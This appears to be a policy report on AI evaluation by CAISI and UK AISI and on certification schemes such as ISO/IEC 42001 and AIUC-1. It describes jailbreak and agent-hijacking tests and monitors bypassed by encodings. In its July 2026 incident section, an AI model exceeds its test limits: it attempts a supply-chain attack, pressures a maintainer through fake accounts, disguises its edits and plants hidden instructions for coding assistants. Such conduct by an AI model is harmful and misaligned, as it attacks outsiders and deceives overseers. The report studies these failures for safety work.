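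Eight months earlier, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to the original R1. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked. CAISI therefore showed that a later version of DeepSeek's models still had a known weakness.

CAISI's next DeepSeek report, on V4 Pro in May 2026, covered capability and cost. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

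pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI rescaled the ability scores so that 200 extra points mean about three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 Pro would solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving. But the gap varied a great deal between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
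| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first three, all well-known public tests. It fell well behind on the two CAISI-built tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and on the partly private ARC-AGI-2. The model may have seen the public questions in training, or CAISI's own tests may happen to measure skills that American developers have emphasised. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which DeepSeek did well. The weighting still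 mattered, because the five subject areas counted equally and ARC-AGI-2, the only reasoning test among the nine that V4 Pro took, therefore counted as much as three mathematics tests together.

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is closer to what the maker of the email agent would need. CAISI placed agents in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, it used one set of scenarios to pick the most successful of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

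CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist attack for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so CAISI rightly stated its conclusion cautiously. Resisting public attacks is weak evidence of security, as CAISI's earlier hijacking experiments had shown.

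The safeguard results were mixed too. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working software attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

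Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

### Whether CAISI can be neutral

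CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, and it compares foreign products with American ones. Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The report measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, but NIST's announcement includes no matching figure for American political narratives. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes no report devoted to an American model since the two from 2024. The newer reports include American models for comparison, so the public gets their scores but no full account of their weaknesses.

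The test conditions can also favour American companies. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its service, but tested the security of the American models with their developers' filters on. This comparison is reasonable for jailbreaks, because a criminal can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. CAISI warns that such users can also remove the model's refusals altogether. The comparison is less fair for hijacking, because a company that builds an email agent on GLM-5.2 has good reason to add filters.

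But CAISI has also published results that its political leadership can't have wanted. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It reproduced some of the Chinese developers' scores to make sure it had set up their models correctly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai because GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

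Tests by Britain's AISI also support CAISI's measurements. AISI used 70 of its own hacking tasks and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. It found V4 Pro level with a model released five months earlier. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, but across five subjects rather than hacking alone. The two institutes work closely together, so AISI's agreement is weaker evidence than an unconnected laboratory's would be, but they used different tests.

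The numbers therefore seem trustworthy as measurements, provided that readers check the set-up. The choice of what to test and publish is not neutral. CAISI could make it neutral by running the same tests on every frontier model, regardless of nationality, and publishing the same report on each, but it would need new instructions to do so. American developers might then be less willing to volunteer their models, which is a drawback under a voluntary system.

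### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the leading role in one kind of testing to agencies other than CAISI. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the government's electronic intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The order does not name CAISI, and requires only consultation with the Commerce Department through the head of NIST.

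The agencies first had to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

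They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Partners such as infrastructure companies may get a model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

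The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without penalty under the section. But the government has other means of stopping a release, such as the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a company may feel it has little choice.

The scheme measures how well a model can hack. A model with a high score needs strong safeguards, but the score does not show whether it has them. Access before release would also let officials test for jailbreaks, but the order does not require such tests, and it does not mention agent hijacking. Even a full set of published results might not help a buyer of the email agent.

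The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps. Important developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new funding. The government would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, which would attract spies and criminals. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that CISA has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

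In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to judge models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and qualified staff. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

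### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over it with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. It was also unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners.

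The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration has given little further explanation, but there is a serious security case for at least some secrecy. If the NSA tests models on software flaws unknown to the public, publishing the tasks would help attackers and spoil the test. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Companies may also share more with the government if they trust it to keep their secrets.

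On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump to ask for the framework to be published. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accepted that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

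In their letter, the signatories argued that if only the largest companies knew the rules, smaller and open-source developers couldn't prepare for them, and the large companies would gain influence over how officials applied them. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while it was writing its own AI laws. They considered public oversight essential because the government could use the process to deny or restrict the public's access to a model.

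The signatories have the better argument about the framework. The security reasons all apply to test items, scores or thresholds, which the order already keeps classified. They don't justify withholding how a company becomes a trusted partner, what officials may do with a model during the 30 days, or how a developer can dispute a designation. Some confidentiality rules might help a spy if published in full, but the government could remove those passages.

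The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information reported that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

### The halt in publication

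A week after Trump signed the order, CAISI's own reports came under the same kind of restriction. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June in "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's summary of that article, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the directive to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and expected CAISI to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

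In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

The halt was not complete. NIST's list shows that CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and one on a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, after its release in August. Under its new name, the unit has also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with particular tasks. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because the AI Action Plan calls for reports on them. If so, the halt mainly prevents reports on American models, and the unit had published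 none of those under the name CAISI.

On 8 November an Associated Press article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a unit with even less independence. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The article also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad given the Chinese reports and the guidance. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

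The centre had no permanent leader either. In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The two anonymous sources described a reporting line and did not allege that any finding had been changed. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, but an informal arrangement is a poor way to get those benefits. Without published rules on who may see, delay or edit a report, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing result was withheld for security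 reasons, withheld as a favour to a company, or never produced because no test took place.

### Money and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. On that basis, UK AISI has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times as many staff. Both funding comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million.

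The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and recommends a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per employee, which would have to cover computing and outside contracts as well as pay. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. A House bill would provide $20 million, the most its sponsors could propose under spending rules.

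IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place staff inside frontier companies and organise a group of outside evaluators. The direct line sounds like the arrangement that worried the Associated Press's critics, and it could help or harm depending on the rules around it. If CAISI had a role defined by law, a permanent director and a duty to publish, its staff could warn senior officials quickly without giving them control over the findings. At present, its director, duties and right to publish depend on the administration.

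## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began testing in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. It has more money and staff than CAISI, and it kept publishing its findings through 2026.

Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Developers give the institute some models before release and, as they do for CAISI, let it switch off the filters when it measures what a model can do.

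Because the time before a release is short, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) described testing in three stages. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they show a surprising jump in ability, staff spend another week or two devising new attacks and examining individual successes and failures. Only a very large jump or a worrying result leads to full red teaming by experts, which can take several weeks.

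The risk in this arrangement is that the less intensive tests in the first step may miss something that the more intensive ones would find. The institute said it did not yet know how often this happens. The first-step tests could miss a lot when applied to safeguards, as CAISI found when it wrote hijacking attacks for one particular model.

### How experts search for a universal jailbreak

To test safeguards, the institute's red-teamers try to extract answers that the developer's policy forbids. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they look for a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is a sensible standard because a jailbreak can get past a refusal and still degrade the answer, as CAISI saw with GLM-5.2.

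A well-defended system has several layers. The developer trains the main model to refuse harmful requests, a separate monitoring model can block an answer before the user sees it, and staff fix jailbreaks as they learn of them. A more capable main model can make the system easier to attack, because an attacker can get a request past the monitor by writing it in an obscure language or encoding that only the main model understands.

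UK AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to break them. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known technique still worked, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

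The second system took about 40 times as long, which is encouraging, but this compares only two systems, and some of the difference may be because one developer had blocked a known trick. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The institute also often found it much easier to jailbreak a model on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

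A buyer can't assume that a more capable model has better safeguards. The institute measured how well models resisted attacks collected in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, then compared the results with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge. Differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

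Seven hours of expert work would probably stop a casual user, but not a criminal group or a hostile government. Once one attacker has done that work, anyone who gets the finished jailbreak can use it until the developer notices and blocks it. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot block the jailbreak on copies that people have already downloaded.

Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure of how well a system resists jailbreaks. In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, the number of queries and their price are more useful to a buyer than the hours a red-teamer spent, as in FAR.AI's leaderboard. In its own 2026 tests, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but only made progress towards one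 for Claude Fable 5.

### What developers and the public learn

The most useful result of testing is an attack that the developer learns about and can block. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The institute also tests the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. These systems are supposed to catch a misbehaving model inside the company, so testing them matters for claims about containment.

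The public gets less information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes general trends and does not name the two systems in its main comparison, so customers cannot tell which one took 10 minutes to break and which took seven hours. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but naming the system once its developer has fixed the flaw would help attackers much less. However, companies that expect embarrassment may stop volunteering their models.

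The institute names models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, when it publishes results on their hacking skill. To learn how well a model's safeguards held up in the institute's tests, readers often have to rely on the developer's own documents.

### Tools for other evaluators

Inspect, the institute's most widely used tool, is an open-source framework released in 2024 for writing tests and running them on different models. A laboratory testing the email agent could use Inspect to give the agent tools, run it on a set of planted messages and score its actions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

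Several later tools help with particular steps:

- Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests.
- Inspect Scout and Transect help reviewers find and check important moments in long transcripts.
- SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can break out of a container, a common kind of software enclosure.
- Optstop saves money by repeating tests where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is precise or stable enough.

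Testers should be careful when using the last of these for security claims, because the results of a series of failed attacks can look stable long before there are enough attempts to rule out a low success rate.

Shared tools make results easier to reproduce and compare, but they also spread mistakes. If Inspect has a bug, two institutes could agree because they both ran the same faulty software.

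The institute also tested its own systems. In April 2026 it reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent did no harm, but the experiment showed that the institute's sandboxes revealed more than their designers intended.

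### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, a routine test went much more seriously wrong, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so that the result would reflect what a capable attacker could do. They ran the test 122 times in total, across seven models.

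| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, corrupting software that the real target might use. It researched the maintainers of a public open-source project, submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, the same technique that threatens the email agent. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

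The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, and noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, because the institute had deliberately left the internet connection open. This system would have received a perfect score on a containment test that only counted escapes. Evaluators therefore also have to check what an agent can do to outsiders with the access it has.

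The institute made the attack more likely in several ways. In some runs, a configuration mistake made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people or attack outsiders. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The agent also went beyond the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so these mistakes don't fully explain its behavior.

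Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs affected each other, so the decisions to attack in the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts with GitHub access tokens that another agent had left behind.

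### Rerunning the attack in simulation

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, then examines why this model behaved as it did.

The technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues describes the experiments. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let it continue in a simulation with no internet access.

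Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. The lack of this instruction therefore probably mattered a great deal in the original test, but an evaluator relying on an instruction alone would still have seen an attack in about one run in eight. Because these reruns began when the model was already about to attack, they show how hard it was to stop, rather than how often it would attack from the beginning of a test.

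The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They then counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
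| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. The low rates for newer Claude models may also partly reflect their greater suspicion that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

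### Who investigated the institute

Both investigators had a stake in the findings, since UK AISI stood to benefit if the model was at fault and Anthropic if the unusual test conditions were. Both still published unfavourable findings about themselves. The institute listed its own mistakes, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

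Neither investigation replaces an outside review of how the institute ran its tests. In August the institute said it intended to have METR conduct one and that the two were still agreeing on its scope. By October it was sharing transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December, so the institute's own account of its conduct is still the fullest available.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. It reported making all three changes it had promised. It has tightened control of internet access, and staff must now justify that access for each test. It monitors tests as they run and aims to flag or block actions outside the task. It has also changed how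 it designs tests and their environments. As part of that change, it had promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

These changes make the tests somewhat less realistic and may also give developers more control over them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said after incidents at outside testers that it would assess their requests for internet access. That is reasonable after an attack on strangers, but it lets a company influence how realistic a test of its own model can be. It would be fairer for developers and evaluators to agree on general safety conditions in advance and apply them to every model.

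In October the institute also published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AISI, 2026). It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear while a model is still in development. A test shortly before release comes too late for those risks. The guidance sets out the technical practices and controls the institute considers most urgent and is meant to inform later standards. It is voluntary, and the institute states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

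### The international network

UK AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

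The network's joint testing exercise on agents, which UK AISI announced in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The email agent could cause such a leak by forwarding a customer's private messages to a stranger. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank products. Running a shared test can show where differences in tools, translation or scoring change a result, before a standards body has to write a test method.

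In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document on best practice in evaluation. Members also discussed problems they had encountered when testing agents. Some members also work in pairs. For example, UK AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to share research findings and collaborate on best practice.

### Access, certificates and independence

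In September 2026, UK AISI lost access to new models when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. Access returned after 17 days. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

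Seventeen days is long enough to rule out much of the expert testing the institute would want to do before a release. The institute had no legal way to object, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it one. Even then, the law might be hard to enforce against an American company with instructions from its own government.

The institute does not certify models either. In 2024 it considered the science too young for that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that it help set requirements for private testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, approve firms that meet them. A buyer of the email agent would then have some assurance that a testing firm was competent, which is part of what AI lacks. They admit that widening the institute's remit would take a political decision.

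Their proposal would also have the institute help British testing firms win contracts. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This role would give the institute a reason to defend the reputation of British firms, even when one of them did poor work. It would be safer for another part of government to promote the industry.

The department that houses the institute already has mixed aims. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, presents the institute's work as a way to "unlock the full potential of AI while keeping people safe". It said "huge strides are being made" on safeguards, whereas the institute itself reported that the improvements were uneven and much more limited outside biology. The press release did mention that every system remained vulnerable, and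 the institute was able to publish the less flattering detail.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could be an honest broker because neither of the two AI superpowers created it. It is more distant from American developers than the US Commerce Department is, but most of the models it needs to test come from American companies, and in September those companies put their own government's request first.

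## How an AI system or company gets certified

UK AISI and CAISI test models but don't issue certificates, so a company that wants one has to go to a private scheme. Some schemes assess only how a company manages its AI, while others also test the product by attacking it. The maker of the email agent could apply to either kind, but its customers would learn about the agent's resistance to attack only from the second.

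### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit from application to surveillance

A company applying for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, first chooses the scope, which is the set of sites, teams and AI activities the certificate will cover. The certifier checks that the scope makes sense and uses it to plan the audit. The email agent's maker could include all its AI work, only the team that develops the agent, or only a tool that its own staff use to sort invoices.

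The company also chooses its controls. According to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide, the standard's annex has 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. In a statement of applicability, the company lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to find out whether people do what the documents require. The auditor examines only a sample because there are too many records to check them all. Suppose the company released 40 updates last year and skipped its own mandatory security test on two of them. An auditor who picks five updates at random has a 76% chance of missing both.

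If the auditor finds a serious breach of the standard, the company has to correct it before it can get a certificate. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns every year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and audits the whole system again before the certificate expires.

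The certificate lists the holder's name and address, the standard, the scope, the dates, and the names of the certifier and its accreditation body. It contains no test scores. A buyer should read the scope first, because a certificate for the invoice tool looks much like one for the email agent. Even a certificate with the right scope is, in Nexurion's words, "not proof a model is safe".

Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that the American audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. The certificate covers how Anthropic governs its AI work. The company's jailbreak results for Claude Fable 5 are separate evidence, and a customer can't infer either from the other.

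A certifier also needs auditors who understand AI, which the general rules don't guarantee. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI, Britain's national standards body, presented it as a way to give companies accredited auditors with "standardized competencies and sufficient rigour". BSI also sells certification, and had certified companies, including KPMG Australia, against ISO/IEC 42001 before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.

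Accreditation also took time. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, was still developing its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers when the government published its plans for the industry in September 2025. BSI now lists UKAS as one of its three accreditors for the standard, alongside an American and a Dutch body. Buyers relying on an older certificate should therefore check whether the certifier was accredited for this standard when the certificate was issued.

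### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 applies to a particular AI agent and includes attacks on that agent. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic.

Its controls fall into six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission illustrates the controls with an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The agent's maker has to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records every tool use. The maker may also require a human to approve sensitive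 actions. A tester then tries to push the agent beyond those limits.

The same controls would suit an email agent that handles invoices. A planted email might still cause the agent to try to change a supplier's payment details, but the tool would block the change or a person would have to approve it. A buyer would learn more about hijacking from this part of AIUC-1 than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

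*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to audit. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The company chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the controls and help the company close them. AIUC then attacks the agent, testing for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools, harmful answers and invented facts. Finally, the outside auditor reviews the evidence. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

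The outside auditors therefore deal mainly with policies, configurations and records. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, offers only an audit of operational controls. AIUC itself runs the attack tests, which matter most for a hijacking claim. AIUC also helps applicants fix their controls before it certifies them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers of management systems to do this, but no accreditation body holds AIUC to a similar rule, because AIUC accredits its own auditors.

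*AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reports more than 5,000 attack scenarios, with more added every quarter. The scenarios cover all the risks that AIUC tests for, and many are variants of the same technique, such as one injection in several languages. Mindgard writes that human testers usually add attacks that build up over several steps.

Even a large number of test scenarios can leave much doubt about one kind of attack. Suppose 500 of the scenarios plant instructions in emails and the agent resists them all. The true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 similar emails would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

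### Quarterly retesting

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent has to pass new technical tests every quarter to keep it, which is an advantage over an annual visit. For example, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that outside experts test the agent's use of tools at least every three months.

According to Mindgard, as of mid-2026 AIUC had not published a procedure for handling agents that fail a quarterly test. A customer who sees a valid certificate therefore can't tell whether the agent passed its last test or failed and is waiting for a repair. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to ask for evidence from the most recent retest.

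Even quarterly tests can miss a change, since an email agent's maker might switch to a new model the day after a test. In its submission on banks, AIUC recommends a new assessment whenever the model or its instructions, filters, tools or permissions change significantly. It would also reassess after a serious incident or a change in the threats, even if the agent stayed the same. When reassessing, the assessor can concentrate on the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. These triggers would make good conditions for any agent certificate, whatever its fixed schedule.

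### Who earns money from AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The auditors earn fees from the companies they audit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money, so it has a reason to be strict.

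The incentive is real but weaker than that reply suggests. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC designs and prices the policies while a partner insurer pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on each policy and may earn more when losses are low. A year of high claims would therefore reduce AIUC's income, but the partner would bear most of the loss.

### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two organisations were offering what they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The review does not seem fully independent, because AIUC may have just helped to fix the agents it tests.

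The joint offering combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. American businesses often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. For the email agent, the accountant might check which employees can open customers' mail on the company's servers, and AIUC would separately test what the agent does with that mail.

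*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls the pairing a promising step but warns that better methods can't make an assessment credible if the assessors lack expertise or independence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon. Ten days after the announcement, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the AICPA had opened a consultation on revising them.

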